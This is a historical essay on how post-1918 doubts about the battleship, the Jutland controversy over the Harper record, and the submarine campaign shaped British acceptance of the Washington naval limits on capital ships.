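# Doubts about the battleship after 1918 and the limits on capital ships

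## Capital ships and the building race of 1919–1921

A capital ship was the largest kind of armoured warship, carrying the heaviest guns that a navy could take to sea. Battleships had the thickest armour, while battle cruisers had guns of the same size but thinner, lighter armour, which made them faster. In the early twentieth century governments ranked one another's navies mainly by counting these ships. Britain ended the First World War with far more of them than any other country and then stopped building, while the United States and Japan continued. In February 1922 these three countries, with France and Italy, signed a treaty at Washington to scrap many of their capital ships and, with a few exceptions, to lay down no more for ten years. The treaty also gave the term a legal definition. According to Naval Gazing's *The Washington Naval Treaty* (2018), a post on a specialist blog, a capital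 ship was any warship of more than 10,000 tons or with guns of more than 8 inches in calibre (the width of the bore), except aircraft carriers, which had their own rules.

### The ship and the doctrine

The capital ships of 1921 descended from HMS *Dreadnought*, which joined the British fleet in 1906. Earlier battleships usually carried four heavy guns and many smaller ones for closer range. The *Dreadnought* carried ten 12-inch guns and, apart from light guns to keep off torpedo boats, nothing smaller. Because all her big guns fired the same shell, her officers could watch the splashes and correct the aim of the whole battery together, which made hitting at long range much easier. Steam turbines drove her at about 21 knots, some three knots faster than earlier battleships.

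HMS *Dreadnought* also made every older battleship second-rate, including Britain's own. A lead in numbers lasted only until the next jump in design, and after the war the Admiralty, the department that ran the British navy, believed that one had just happened. At Jutland in 1916, the only major battle between the British and German battle fleets, shells had reached the magazines of several British ships and blown them up. Designers in every large navy then went back to work on guns and armour. Admiral David Beatty, who became First Sea Lord (the navy's professional head) in November 1919, argued in July 1920 that HMS *Hood*, a new British battle cruiser, had reset the standard just as the *Dreadnought* had done. His argument appears in *Decline of the Dreadnought* (Gamble, 1993), a dissertation on how Britain came to accept the Washington treaty. Naval officers called the newest ships "post-Jutland",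 and the quarrels of 1920 and 1921 were largely about how many of them each power would have.

The case for owning capital ships came in large part from Alfred Thayer Mahan, an American naval officer who published *The Influence of Sea Power upon History, 1660–1783* in 1890. He argued that because water was the chief medium of transport, a country that controlled the main shipping routes grew rich on them and could shut a rival out. To gain that control, it had to destroy the enemy's battle fleet or pen it in harbour, after which the enemy's merchant ships could either stay in port or be captured. Picking off merchant ships one at a time was not enough. Mahan therefore held that a navy should concentrate its strongest ships and value the power of the whole fleet above that of any one vessel. A weaker navy could still make trouble by staying in a well-defended port as what naval writers call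 a fleet in being, because the stronger side then had to keep up a tiring blockade.

The French Jeune École, a rival school to Mahan's, wanted to avoid battle and attack the enemy's commerce directly. Mahan called commerce raiding, as a way of winning a war, "a most dangerous delusion", because a navy that scattered its ships to hunt merchantmen would lose them one by one to a concentrated fleet. His argument assumed that raiders had to operate on the surface, where big ships could catch them, and submarines would weaken that assumption. The historian Paul Kennedy has since criticized Mahan's doctrine on other grounds, arguing that railways and industry had already shifted the advantage toward large land powers by Mahan's time. Gamble replies that British statesmen of the period would still have found Mahan the more useful guide, and their beliefs matter more for explaining the events of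 1921 than whether they were right.

The belief was strong in official Britain. The Admiralty told the Cabinet in October 1919 that the country owed its leading place among nations to its long pre-eminence at sea. Leo Amery, who spoke for the Admiralty in the House of Commons, made a narrower technical case there in August 1921 (Hansard, 1921). He said that among surface ships, the bigger, better-armed and better-armoured one wins. As proof he cited Jutland and the 1914 battles of Coronel and the Falkland Islands, which were fought five weeks apart and each won by the side with the heavier ships. All three battles were between surface ships, so they could not settle whether a submarine or an aeroplane might sink the winner. Amery granted that this was the real issue, but said that neither had yet reached that point.

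### Three building programmes

The American programme dated from 1916, when President Woodrow Wilson called for "incomparably the most adequate navy in the world" and Congress authorised sixteen capital ships. Late in 1918 his administration announced another large programme. The Americans dropped it at the Paris peace conference in exchange for British support for the League of Nations, but, as Gamble recounts, work on the 1916 ships continued. According to Amery, twelve of them displaced more than 43,000 tons each and would be ready by the end of 1924 or early 1925. He also counted four battleships of 32,600 tons with 16-inch guns, and considered even these considerably more powerful than Britain's wartime battleships.

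Japan was working toward what its navy called the eight-eight fleet, made up of eight new battleships and eight new battle cruisers. Amery told the Commons that one of these sixteen ships was already complete, that another seven would follow by 1925, and that Japan had voted the money for the remaining eight, due by 1928.

Britain had the *Hood*. The Admiralty had agreed in March 1919 to cancel her three sister ships, partly because the German fleet was gone and partly because merchant shipbuilders needed the slipways. Gamble notes a further reason, that the design predated Jutland, so even the *Hood* belongs in the British column only on a generous reading. That August the Cabinet told the armed services to plan on no great war for ten years, and ruled out new naval construction. In March 1922 the government's spokesman presented the halt as a lead given to the world, which two other powers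 had declined to follow (Hansard 1922), but at the time it was mostly a way of saving money.

The halt conflicted with the One-Power Standard, the policy that ministers announced next. Walter Long, the First Lord (the Admiralty's political head), told the Commons on 17 March 1920 that the navy "should not be inferior in strength to the navy of any other power". Before 1914 the usual rule had been to match the next two navies combined, so this was a large step down, though Hansard (1920) records Long presenting it as a principle that all past governments had shared. He added that only the American navy was close to Britain's, and that the idea of competing with it was repugnant. But a standard tied to the strongest foreign fleet left Congress to decide how much Britain must build. The Admiralty had already told the Cabinet in October 1919 that Britain must either persuade the United States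 to cut the 1916 programme or start building within a year.

The standard also left open how to measure naval strength, and whether Britain was in danger depended a good deal on the measure used. Gamble takes Long to have meant capital ships in full commission, and by that count Britain was comfortable in 1920. Beatty thought total numbers misleading and wanted to compare post-Jutland ships. Winston Churchill, then Secretary of State for War and Air, proposed to take into account men, gunfire, armour and the handling of vessels of every class.

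### Counting the ships

In November 1920 the Admiralty gave the Cabinet a projection for 1924–25, in which one column assumed that Britain would build the eight capital ships Beatty wanted. The following March a member of Parliament asked how many ships in each navy would incorporate the lessons of the war. Sir James Craig, Amery's predecessor as the Admiralty's spokesman, answered (Hansard, 1921). The table shows both counts.

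| What the Admiralty counted | Britain | United States | Japan | Britain with eight new ships |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-Jutland ships over 40,000 tons, 1924–25 | 1 | 12 | 8 | 9 |
| Ships of at least 30,000 tons with guns of 14 inches or more, 1924–25 | 13 | 11 | 4 | 13 |
| Ships of at least 25,000 tons with smaller guns, 1924–25 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Craig's answer: ships with the war's lessons, 1924 | 1 | 18 | 8 | not given |
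| Craig's answer: the same, 1925 | 1 | 18 | 11 | not given |

The American figure rises from 12 to 18 because the two counts used different tests. The Cabinet paper counted only ships of post-Jutland design and more than 40,000 tons. Craig's questioner asked only about the lessons of the war and set no minimum size, which adds Amery's four battleships of 32,600 tons and brings the total to 16. The other two are probably the *Tennessee* and the *California*, which joined the fleet in 1920 and 1921 with 14-inch guns. StrategyPage's *An Overlooked Angle on the Naval Arms Limitation Treaties*, a web briefing that gives no sources for its table, also lists 18 American ships, but it counts everything due for completion between 1920 and 1926. Japan's figure rose from 8 to 11 in a single year, apparently because the second count included ships that were funded but not yet under way, since Craig's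 questioner had asked about building proposals as well as ships in hand.

Both counts give Britain one ship, and Beatty used this to warn that the country would fall to third place at sea. That ranking holds only for the newest class. Across all three of the Admiralty's classes, Britain has 18 ships, the United States 27 and Japan 16, which puts Britain second. Beatty would have replied that the older ships could not survive a fight with the new ones. Amery said as much in August 1921, when he described earlier ships as liable to instant destruction through their magazines. Amery was asking Parliament for money for new ships at the time. He was also describing how one shell-firing ship fares against another, and he did not mention distance, weather or numbers.

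### What the ships cost

Prices for a single ship differed by more than half. The *Hood* had cost about £6 million, according to *The British Naval Programme* (1921), an editorial in the New Zealand newspaper The Dominion. H. H. Asquith, the former prime minister, guessed that four new ships would cost nearly £30 million, or about £7.5 million each. The Admiralty's figure in 1920 was £38 million for four, or £9.5 million each. The figures differed partly because prices were changing quickly and partly because the ships differed in size. The design that the navy's chief constructor drew up in July 1920 displaced 48,000 tons and was 112 feet wide. Gamble points out that no royal dockyard could take a ship wider than 100 feet, so the new design would also have needed a bigger dock.

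In August 1920 the Admiralty put to the Cabinet a full programme of £84.5 million, about equal to the whole navy budget of £84 million for 1920–21. Of this, £81.7 million would pay for eight capital ships in two yearly batches, a minelayer, two conversions to aircraft carriers and the completion of various smaller craft. The rest was for more carrier work and a floating dock. The Cabinet made no commitment. In the summer of 1921 it approved four capital ships, on which the first year's spending was just over £2 million by Amery's figures. When the Washington conference opened that November, Britain had spent very little on new capital ships and the United States had spent a great deal.

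The pound's fall against the dollar makes the two countries' spending hard to compare. An Admiralty answer of March 1920, in Hansard (1920), put American navy estimates only £1 million above the British at the normal exchange rate, but £28 million above them, at £112 million, at the then-current rate. Century Ireland's *America increases naval expenditure while calling for worldwide disarmament*, a modern account of the news of December 1920, reports that the American admiral in charge of ship construction expected to need $119 million in the next fiscal year, up from $59 million. That same month, the Secretary of the Navy, Josephus Daniels, was calling for an international conference to cut arms spending.

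Gamble concludes that the race was unwelcome but that Britain could have afforded it. Four ships at £38 million, spread over three years, would have cost under £13 million a year out of a national budget of more than £1,400 million. That was, however, more than a fifth of the £60 million a year that the Cabinet had set as its target for the navy in August 1919. The spending might also have continued, since Churchill wanted four ships a year for four or five years. He told the Commons, in the debate that The Dominion reported, that without new ships Britain would remain a great power "only on sufferance", an argument about rank as much as about winning battles. Amery thought it unlikely that the other powers would offer to scrap ships already built or building, but the American Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, made that offer on the conference's opening day.

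Historians disagree about why governments gave up ships that their admirals still called the basis of sea power. Gamble argues that the British Cabinet had stopped believing the admirals and was readier to give up a ship that a torpedo or bomb might sink. Most of the historians he surveys point to money instead, and Raymond Buell, writing in 1922, already described British finances as close to anarchy. American competition might have been enough without either, because a country that cannot win a building race has reason to stop it on the best terms available. Voters worn out by the war also wanted lower taxes, whatever they thought of battleships. These explanations overlap, but they predict different evidence. If doubt about the battleship led to the decision, the people who made it should have expressed that doubt beforehand. If debt, war-weariness or American competition led to it, a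 cabinet that trusted the battleship completely would also have agreed to the limits.

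## The Battle of Jutland and the quarrel over it

The two battle fleets met in the North Sea off Denmark on 31 May 1916 and fought through that night. Gamble traces much of the British government's later doubt about the battleship to this battle and the long quarrel over it.

Fear of the torpedo had shaped British plans well before then. By 1914 the Admiralty had given up the traditional close blockade of an enemy's coast, because mines and torpedoes made the shallow water there too dangerous. The Grand Fleet, which held most of Britain's modern battleships, waited at Scapa Flow in the Orkney Islands and closed the gap between Scotland and Norway, while minefields and a smaller force closed the Channel. Germany's High Seas Fleet had fewer ships, so its admirals refused to fight the whole Grand Fleet and hoped to catch part of it alone.

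### The battle

At the end of May Admiral Reinhard Scheer sent out his battle cruisers under Franz Hipper as bait to draw the British battle cruisers over waiting submarines, and he followed with his battleships in case a larger fight developed. British intelligence knew that something was moving, but the Admiralty misread the signals and told Admiral Sir John Jellicoe, commander of the Grand Fleet, that only Hipper was coming out. Jellicoe steamed east towards Denmark and sent Beatty, who then led the battle cruisers, to scout further south.

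Beatty had six battle cruisers to Hipper's five. He also had four of the newest and fastest British battleships, on loan from Jellicoe, but he left them behind in his hurry to catch the Germans. The historian Chuck Steele writes in a 2021 article on Beatty's career that he also wasted his advantage in range. His guns could fire more than 20,000 yards, but he opened fire at about 3.45 in the afternoon from somewhere between 16,000 and 18,000 yards, well within range of Hipper's guns. The *Indefatigable* blew up at 4.02 and the *Queen Mary* at 4.26, killing more than 2,000 men. Hipper was meanwhile leading Beatty towards Scheer. When Beatty sighted the German battleships, he turned north, and they followed him towards Jellicoe.

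Beatty told Jellicoe little about where the Germans were or which way they were heading. Jellicoe still formed his battleships into a line across Scheer's path, a position known as crossing the T. Ships in the crossing line can fire all their heavy guns to one side, while those coming at them head-on can use only their front guns. A third British battle cruiser, the *Invincible*, blew up, but Scheer had to turn away. When he came back, he ran into the same line. To cover his second escape he sent in his destroyers, small fast ships that carried torpedoes. Jellicoe turned his battleships away from the torpedoes, and the two battle lines lost touch. After dark the German ships broke through behind the British, who had not trained for night fighting, and reached home.

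| | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Modern battleships present | 28 | 16 |
| Battle cruisers present | 9 | 5 |
| Destroyers present | 78 | 61 |
| Ships sunk | 14 | 11 |
| Tonnage sunk | 112,000 | 62,000 |
| Killed and wounded | 6,768 | 3,058 |

Scheer's fleet included some older battleships, probably six, which is the usual figure. Gamble counts nine, but his list then adds up to 102 German warships, against the 99 that Cambridge University Press gives. Neither side lost a modern battleship. The British dead numbered 6,094, about twice the German killed and wounded together, according to a Cambridge University Press blog post.

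Jellicoe reported his fleet ready for action again on the evening of 2 June. Scheer admitted a month later that his own needed at least five more weeks in port. The naval history site Navy General Board points out that he took it to sea again on 18 August, contrary to the common belief that Jutland kept the Germans in port for good. But the two fleets never fought again, and the blockade of Germany went on as before.

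### Two readings of the result

Andrew Lambert, a naval historian at King's College London, argues in an article for The Conversation that Britain won the battle because it kept command of the oceans, and with it the blockade that was cutting Germany off from food and raw materials. Jellicoe did not need to destroy the High Seas Fleet to keep that advantage, but he could have lost it by losing Britain's only modern battle fleet. Churchill made the same point when he called Jellicoe the only man on either side "who could have lost the war in an afternoon". Scheer decided not to risk another such battle, and Germany turned to unrestricted submarine warfare, which brought the United States into the war. Lambert rejects the view that nothing came of the battle and concludes that the victory settled the outcome of the whole war.

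Lambert, in his foreword to *The First World War at Sea*, a collection of papers from a centenary conference, calls Jutland a tactical stalemate that did not change the strategic situation. Britain controlled the exits from the North Sea both before and after the battle. On this reading, the battleships still served their purpose, because confining an enemy's fleet to harbour was enough by Mahan's standard, and the Grand Fleet largely did so until the war ended.

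Few people in Britain saw it that way in June 1916. They had expected another Trafalgar, the battle of 1805 in which Nelson destroyed a French and Spanish fleet. The Admiralty's first report to the King was little more than a list of lost ships, and the Daily News conceded defeat. Sir Maurice Hankey, who had been secretary of the War Council, called the battle the bitterest disappointment of a disappointing war. Captain Herbert Richmond, one of the navy's more original thinkers, dined with a group of captains and noted in his diary that they all thought it a failure and could "hardly bear to speak of it."

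Jellicoe explained his caution about torpedoes in *The Grand Fleet, 1914–16*, published in February 1919. He wrote that chance played a large part in torpedo warfare, that he had expected the Germans to bring many more destroyers than he had, and that he could leave nothing to chance with a fleet on which the Empire depended. In fact he had 78 destroyers and Scheer had 61. The German destroyers sank none of his battleships, but the threat of their torpedoes persuaded him to turn the most powerful fleet in the world away from a beaten enemy. A sceptic could fairly ask what use such a fleet was if its commander dared not risk it. A U.S. Naval Institute article on the later treaties takes the sceptical view that the war had no decisive capital-ship battle, "only a clash off Jutland".

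Both sides accept nearly all the same facts but disagree about what a battle fleet is for. Jellicoe's caution was sensible and Jutland was a success if the fleet's job was to deny the enemy the use of the sea, but the navy failed if its job was to destroy the enemy's fleet. Oddly, the Admiralty under Beatty leaned towards the harsher view. When Sir Julian Corbett, the official historian, covered Jutland in a 1923 volume, the Admiralty attached a disclaimer, which Steele quotes, objecting to his tendency "to minimize the importance of seeking battle". Corbett's argument was probably the best one available for saying that the battleships had been worth having, whereas Beatty wanted battleships that would win battles, and none had done so in the war.

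### What the designers learned

The three British battle cruisers blew up in much the same way. A German shell hit a turret and set fire to cordite, the propellant for the guns, and the flash ran down to the magazine, where the ship stored the rest. Beatty told his flagship's captain that there was "something wrong with our bloody ships today". Historians differ over the cause. Gamble blames the design, which lacked baffles between turret and magazine, and notes that the Germans had already found and corrected the same fault. Steele puts more weight on the crews, who stowed and handled ammunition unsafely to fire faster. A Cambridge University Press publication adds that cordite fires were more likely to end in a magazine explosion than fires in the German ships. Beatty's flagship, the *Lion*, survived a similar turret fire, and her chief gunner had tightened the handling rules beforehand.

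The answer affected how much money the navy needed, since a captain could enforce safer drill at almost no cost and a new hull cost millions. The battle also gave good evidence that existing battleships were tough. The four that Beatty had left behind covered his run north under heavy fire from Scheer's main force. All four came home, and in Gamble's account they did more damage than they suffered. Trevor Wilson, a historian whom Gamble cites, concludes that apart from the flaw in the British battle cruisers, Jutland showed how much damage the ships of both navies could withstand. This did not prove that the older battleships could beat the much larger new ships with 16-inch guns, but it fits poorly with Amery's claim that earlier ships were liable to instant destruction.

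Beatty based his case for new ships on the more pessimistic lesson of Jutland. In July 1920 he proposed "replacement based on war experience", which would let Britain build without openly racing the United States. Ships completed before the war would be replaced after fifteen years, and post-Jutland ships after twenty. By that rule HMS *Dreadnought* was due for replacement in 1921, and all other prewar capital ships by 1929. He used this calculation to arrive at his request for eight new ships.

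The calculation affected the later limits in two ways. It lowered the value of the old ships. Once the First Sea Lord had told ministers that most of his fleet was out of date, he could hardly persuade them that scrapping a good part of it would be a disaster, particularly as old ships still needed crews, fuel and repairs. The calculation also raised the value of the few ships that reflected the lessons of 1916, which intensified the race, because every new American or Japanese ship now counted for more than several British ones. The U.S. Naval Institute article shows how strong the preference for such ships was by the time of the Washington conference, where Britain insisted on keeping the *Hood* and Japan its new battleship *Mutsu*, and both succeeded.

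Contempt for old ships made it easier for every navy to accept a treaty that scrapped them. The value that admirals set on new ones made a halt to construction a large sacrifice for the United States, which had the most under way, but attractive to Britain, which had one such ship and would have to pay to build more.

### The Harper record

Jellicoe and Beatty began to fall out within days of the battle. Jellicoe complained to Beatty that their flagships had given different positions, which had put him out very much. By July Beatty's wife was writing that there was little to say except to curse Jellicoe "for not going at them". Each man had followers in the navy, and after the war they argued in print.

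In January 1919 Admiral Sir Rosslyn Wemyss, Beatty's predecessor as First Sea Lord, asked Captain J. E. T. Harper to compile a plain chronological record of the battle from Admiralty documents. Before Harper had got far, Jellicoe brought out his book, and in the same month Carlyon Bellairs, a former naval officer who sat in Parliament, published *The Battle of Jutland: The Sowing and the Reaping*. Bellairs made eleven charges, the first of which was defective preparation for war. Several faulted Jellicoe for turning away from the destroyers and losing contact with the Germans during the night, and the last was that nobody had sent out the ships at Harwich to help. He thought Britain had not missed so great an opportunity since it refused to conciliate the American colonies.

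Harper handed in his record in October 1919. The deputy chief of the naval staff, who had served under Beatty, left its approval to Beatty, who was to become First Sea Lord a week later. A few days later Walter Long, the First Lord, promised the House of Commons that the Admiralty would publish it. Beatty thought the record unfair to his battle cruisers and ordered changes. Long cancelled the changes that seemed to damage Jellicoe, and in May 1920 a compromise version went to the printer. Beatty then asked for further changes, including a preface, which Jellicoe called "distinctly inaccurate as to facts".

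Beatty had an arguable case on some points. Navigators in 1916 plotted their positions crudely, and Jellicoe wrote that conflicting reports had added to his confusion during the battle. But Beatty was revising the history of his own conduct, and according to Gamble, his first changes protected the reputation of the force he had commanded. *The Jutland Controversy and the Harper Record* (Yamaguchi, 2016) describes Harper strongly resisting changes that he thought falsified the facts.

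Long looked for a way out by asking Corbett to write a different introduction. Corbett referred him to the publishers of the official history, who asked the Admiralty in August to hold back Harper's work because it would hurt their sales. Long and Beatty agreed to hand it to Corbett as raw material, and Beatty commissioned two officers, the Dewar brothers, to write another study of the battle. Lambert considers their account discredited and says they wrote it to serve Beatty's agenda.

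By September newspapers were writing about the deadlock. The Western Morning News absolved Jellicoe and blamed "other influences", in a passage that the Otago Daily Times' *The Jutland Battle* (1920) reprinted for New Zealand readers. At the end of October The Times warned that growing suspicion about the battle was bad for the country and for its trust in the navy, according to the Wanganui Herald's *Story of Jutland* (1920). Wemyss publicly attacked Long's integrity.

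Craig told Parliament in late October that the Admiralty would not publish the account after all. He said that new German material had come to light and that a record based on British evidence alone would be one-sided (Hansard, *Battle of Jutland*). The objection was reasonable, but Harper had worked from British documents from the start, and Long knew that when he promised publication. On 4 November the prime minister, David Lloyd George, gave way in part and promised to issue the original reports, despatches and signals (Hansard, 1920). His promise did not cover Harper's charts, which reconciled the tracks of the different ships, because Craig classed them as official interpretation. On 22 November Rear-Admiral Adair asked whether the publishers' interests justified dishonouring the First Lord's promise. Craig replied, in Hansard, that the prime minister had ruled out any such influence,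 but the publishers had asked the Admiralty three months earlier to withhold the record.

The Admiralty finally published Harper's record in 1927. A reviewer for the U.S. Naval Institute found it "very mild and harmless" and saw nothing in it to explain the turmoil.

The quarrel came at a bad time for the navy's building plans. Beatty wrote his July 1920 paper on new ships three days after Jellicoe objected to the preface. The Admiralty's formal request to the Cabinet for eight capital ships is dated 22 November, the day of Adair's question. On 8 December Craig again refused to publish the charts, and the Cabinet, instead of approving the ships, agreed to an inquiry into the place of the capital ship in the navy.

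Gamble believes that the controversy deepened ministers' loss of confidence in the battleship, but most of the public argument was about admirals. Bellairs wanted the battle fleet to fight harder, not to be abolished, and Beatty's supporters believed in big ships as firmly as Jellicoe's. The controversy instead damaged the Admiralty's credibility. Its committee on the lessons of the war had reported in December 1919 that "nothing has happened to displace the Battleship from her position", and the Cabinet had to decide whether to trust that judgement while the department was visibly rewriting its account of the war's one fleet action. Doubts about the battleship were older than the public row. In November 1919, when Harper's record was only a month old, a member of the Cabinet's Finance Committee had asked Long whether the time was approaching to abolish large ships. Long answered that the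 Sea Lords unanimously disagreed.

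## The submarine and the campaign against the battleship

Jutland gave people reasons to doubt the admirals, and the submarine gave them a reason to doubt the battleship itself. Critics argued that submarines could sink battleships and that battleships could not protect merchant ships from submarines, but they seldom distinguished the two claims. Either could be true without the other. A battleship that no torpedo could sink would have been no help to a grain ship under attack off Ireland, and a navy might need battleships to hold back the enemy's surface fleet even if torpedoes sank some of them.

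### Percy Scott's letter

Admiral Sir Percy Scott had spent his career improving British naval gunnery, so his attack on the big-gun ship carried some weight. In *Fifty Years in the Royal Navy*, Scott (1919) recalled that he wrote a letter to the press in December 1913 but held it back because a member of Parliament feared that opponents of naval spending would use it to cut the naval estimates. He sent a letter to The Times on 4 June 1914, after the Admiralty had published the estimates. He argued that Britain had enough battleships and should spend the money for new ones on submarines and aircraft instead.

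The Dominion printed a long text of Scott's argument that August as *Submarine Menace* (1914). He considered the jobs of a warship one at a time. Battleships existed to bombard ports, blockade coasts and cover landings, or to stop an enemy from doing so, and he thought no captain would dare come within sight of a coast that submarines guarded. They also existed to fight the enemy's fleet, but he expected both sides to lock their fleets in harbour. He was fairly calm about commerce, because submarines and aircraft could close the exits from the North Sea and the Mediterranean, and he found it difficult to see how anyone could then do British trade much harm. He also said, though, that an island with many harbours and much shipping was at a disadvantage against an enemy with submarines, but he seems to have meant ships near the coast.

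Five admirals answered Scott in print. Sir Francis Bridgeman, a former First Sea Lord, called submarines "inaccurate and undeveloped weapons", and Lord Charles Beresford said that they could operate only by day and that a machine-gun could put one out of action. According to The Press' *Naval Warfare* (1914), the Berlin Post said that Germany would not copy Britain but would gratefully inherit supremacy at sea. Giving up battleships would put a navy at risk if its rivals kept theirs. Scott never took this risk seriously. *Naval Programme* (1921), a report in the same New Zealand newspaper, reports his argument that Britain should take its own measures whatever other countries were doing. In July 1914 he also warned that submarines would not make defence cheaper, because the navy would need so many of them, as The Press' *Naval Affairs* (1914) reported.

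| Scott's prediction, June 1914 | What happened by 1918 |
|---|---|
| No warship would approach a coast guarded by submarines | Britain gave up close blockade. But German cruisers shelled English towns, and Allied battleships bombarded the Dardanelles until a submarine sank two of them in May 1915 |
| Both sides would lock up their battleships | Largely true of Germany. The Grand Fleet spent long periods in harbour but went to sea with destroyers around it |
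| Submarines could break into any harbour | No German submarine sank a battleship at Scapa Flow, even before the base had proper defences |
| Ships that hunted submarines would be courting disaster | The Allies destroyed well over a hundred German boats |
| Trade on the high seas would be fairly safe | German submarines got out past the barriers and sank millions of tons of shipping |

Scott claimed in 1919 that the war had proved his critics wrong on every point. He was right that submarines could operate at night and sink large warships, and most of the admirals who mocked him were badly wrong. But he relied too much on submarines to protect trade and did not foresee how far they would go in attacking it.

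### Battleships and the torpedo

On 22 September 1914 a single German submarine, U-9, sank the old British armoured cruisers *Aboukir*, *Hogue* and *Cressy*, which were patrolling slowly without destroyers in the southern North Sea. On New Year's Day 1915 U-24 torpedoed and sank the battleship *Formidable* while she was on patrol and exercise in the Channel, according to World War 1 Naval Combat's *Major Warships Sunk in World War 1 1915*. That May another submarine sank the battleships *Triumph* and *Majestic* off the Dardanelles. Submarines later sank the battleships *Cornwallis* and *Britannia*.

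The French lost three battleships to U-boats. According to their entries in an online register of U-boat attacks, *Suffren* went down off Portugal in November 1916 with all 648 men aboard, and *Gaulois* sank off Greece a month later. The *Danton*, a newer ship of a type between the old battleships and the *Dreadnought*, sank in March 1917 after two torpedoes hit her. The French Ministry of Culture notes that she had a torpedo boat with her and that her captain had received a warning and taken precautions.

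All these ships were of types that the *Dreadnought* had made second-rate. Captain Alfred Dewar, one of the brothers whom Beatty had set to work on Jutland, made this point in a reply to Scott, which the Manawatu Herald carried as *Battleship or Submarine?* (1921). He put the number of modern battleships sunk by submarines at "nil". He counted six old ones, but a Turkish destroyer had sunk one of these, the *Goliath*, so the British total was five. Some attacks went badly for the submarine. According to a U.S. Naval Institute account, HMS *Dreadnought* sighted a periscope on 18 March 1915, steamed at it at 17.5 knots and rammed the boat seven minutes later. The dead included Otto Weddigen, who had commanded U-9 the previous September.

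Dewar's figure of nil is correct, but it shows less than he wanted it to, partly because the Germans seldom tried. Spindler (1926), a German rear admiral who had worked on submarine construction at the Ministry of Marine, wrote that submarines were free for purely military work in only two periods, from August 1914 until the campaign against merchant ships began in 1915, and again in the summer of 1916. At first they hunted singly, and most cruises achieved nothing. In 1916 the Germans placed them in groups to catch the Grand Fleet while the German fleet was at sea. Scott added that British torpedoes had often run under their targets or failed to explode, so the survival of German battleships proved little. He also argued that German submarine officers had lacked the nerve to enter Scapa Flow in 1914, when it had no defences.

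Nobody can test the nerve of German officers, and the torpedo argument explains only part of the record. In November 1916 the British submarine J1 hit two modern German battleships, and both reached home. Large modern ships could survive at least some hits that would have sunk older ones.

The protection around battleships is the other part of the explanation. Scott told an interviewer in December 1920 that they had spent four years in port and, when they did come out, were "treated as glass" behind whole flotillas of destroyers, according to the Lyttelton Times' *The Navy* (1920). He argued that if Britain built more battleships, it would have to build escorts for them too. During one scare at Scapa Flow, the fleet flagship, the *Iron Duke*, lay with a large collier on one side and two meat ships on the other to absorb torpedoes, according to a naval officer's memoir quoted in the New Zealand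 Herald's *Submarine's Triumph* (1920).

Admiral Sir Doveton Sturdee, the victor of the Falkland Islands, replied that he could not remember submarines ever preventing the Grand Fleet from going to sea. He was right that they had not kept it in harbour, but they did limit where it went. On 19 August 1916, when Scheer came out again after Jutland, submarines sank two British light cruisers, and Jellicoe and Beatty then agreed to keep the battleships out of the southern North Sea except in an emergency. The Spectator (1921) fairly judged that capital ships had not been driven from the sea, thanks largely to their destroyers, but that "doubt has been implanted in every mind" about a war with more submarines and aircraft.

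### The attack on merchant ships

The German navy went to war with no plan for using submarines against trade. Spindler says it thought of them as one of many auxiliaries and expected the battleships to play the decisive part. During the war it hurriedly built submarines and put 343 new ones into service. Some sank merchant ships around Britain without warning in 1915, but Germany then held them back, and resumed the campaign without restrictions in February 1917. By the usual count, the Allies and neutral countries lost about 880,000 tons of merchant shipping to enemy action in April 1917, nearly all of it to submarines. British yards launched only about 1.2 million tons in all of 1917.

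Admiral William Sims, who came to London that month to command American naval forces, had not known how serious the position was. The Spectator (1920), reviewing his book, reported his conclusion that without a much better defence the submarines would sweep merchant ships from the seas and Germany would win. A small number of submarines did the damage. Spindler counted about 60 at the North Sea bases in the summer of 1917, of which about 23 were at sea at any one time and only a third of those, about eight, were in their hunting areas, though others worked from Flanders and the Mediterranean.

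The Grand Fleet could do nothing directly about those boats, but convoys could. Gamble credits Admiral Sir Alexander Duff, head of the Admiralty's anti-submarine division, with influencing Jellicoe, by then First Sea Lord, to adopt them. Merchant ships began to cross in escorted groups in May 1917, and the practice spread over the summer. Twenty ships sailing together are not much easier to find in an ocean than one, so most submarines found no ships where they had earlier met one after another. A submarine that did find a convoy had time to fire at only a few of the ships before the escorts reached it. The escorts also no longer had to search for submarines, because the submarines had to come to them.

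Monthly shipping losses had fallen to about 400,000 tons by December and ran at around 300,000 in the first half of 1918. Spindler conceded that the convoy had become a very great obstacle and that, by the end, attacking a protected one put the submarine at risk. He denied that the Allies had mastered the submarine, arguing that new construction was still replacing the seven or so boats lost each month. His point about the number of boats is fair, but they were sinking about a third as much tonnage as in April 1917.

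Spindler was defending the submarine ahead of a League of Nations disarmament conference, and he emphasized how many people Britain needed to resist it. He counted 112,000 Germans who built, repaired and manned submarines, and 770,000 people in Britain who manned and supplied patrol craft or built replacements for lost ships. The British figure includes shipbuilders who would have had work anyway, but even with a generous allowance for them, the submarine campaign occupied several times as many people in Britain as in Germany. Spindler says Allied countermeasures destroyed 166 submarines, including 37 sunk by mines and 33 by depth charges, which explode under water at a set depth.

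Battleships did very little of this work, though the *Dreadnought* did ram Weddigen's boat. The fleet protected trade indirectly, and the value of that protection was clearest when it failed. In October 1917 two German light cruisers caught a convoy between Norway and Shetland and sank both escorting destroyers and nine merchant ships. Sailing in convoy had made merchant ships easier to defend against submarines but more tempting to surface raiders, and the Grand Fleet began to send battleships to cover the Norwegian route. Dewar argued that if Britain had owned only submarines in 1914, enemy cruisers would have swept its commerce from the sea in a month.

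He had a strong case, and it leaves the battleship with a real but limited job. It kept German surface ships away so that small vessels could fight the submarines. But the Grand Fleet needed destroyers to guard it, and the convoys were short of destroyers. Scott and Dewar both said little about how many battleships the job required.

### The Post-War Questions Committee

In September 1919 Lord Fisher, who as First Sea Lord had created the *Dreadnought*, declared that "the whole Navy has to be scrapped", according to *Naval Programme*. His reason was the aeroplane more than the submarine. He expected aircraft to dominate war at sea and thought the only way to avoid them was to go underwater. He was predicting what future aircraft would do, since those of 1914–1918 had done almost no harm to warships at sea.

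The Admiralty had already set up a committee of serving officers to study the lessons of the war. Its secret report of 27 March 1920, *Final Report of the Post-War Questions Committee* (Phillimore, Doughty and colleagues, 1920), opened with a long preface on whether the capital ship would survive as a surface vessel, because opinion "especially in the Press" held that it would not. The committee first argued from history that the capital ship had survived the changes from oars to sail, sail to steam and wood to iron, and then the mine and the torpedo. Navies had tried to destroy it with small craft since the days of the fireship, and each time it had been improved and had kept its position. In the committee's view, the French navy had never recovered from economising on battleships in favour of torpedo boats at the end of the nineteenth century.

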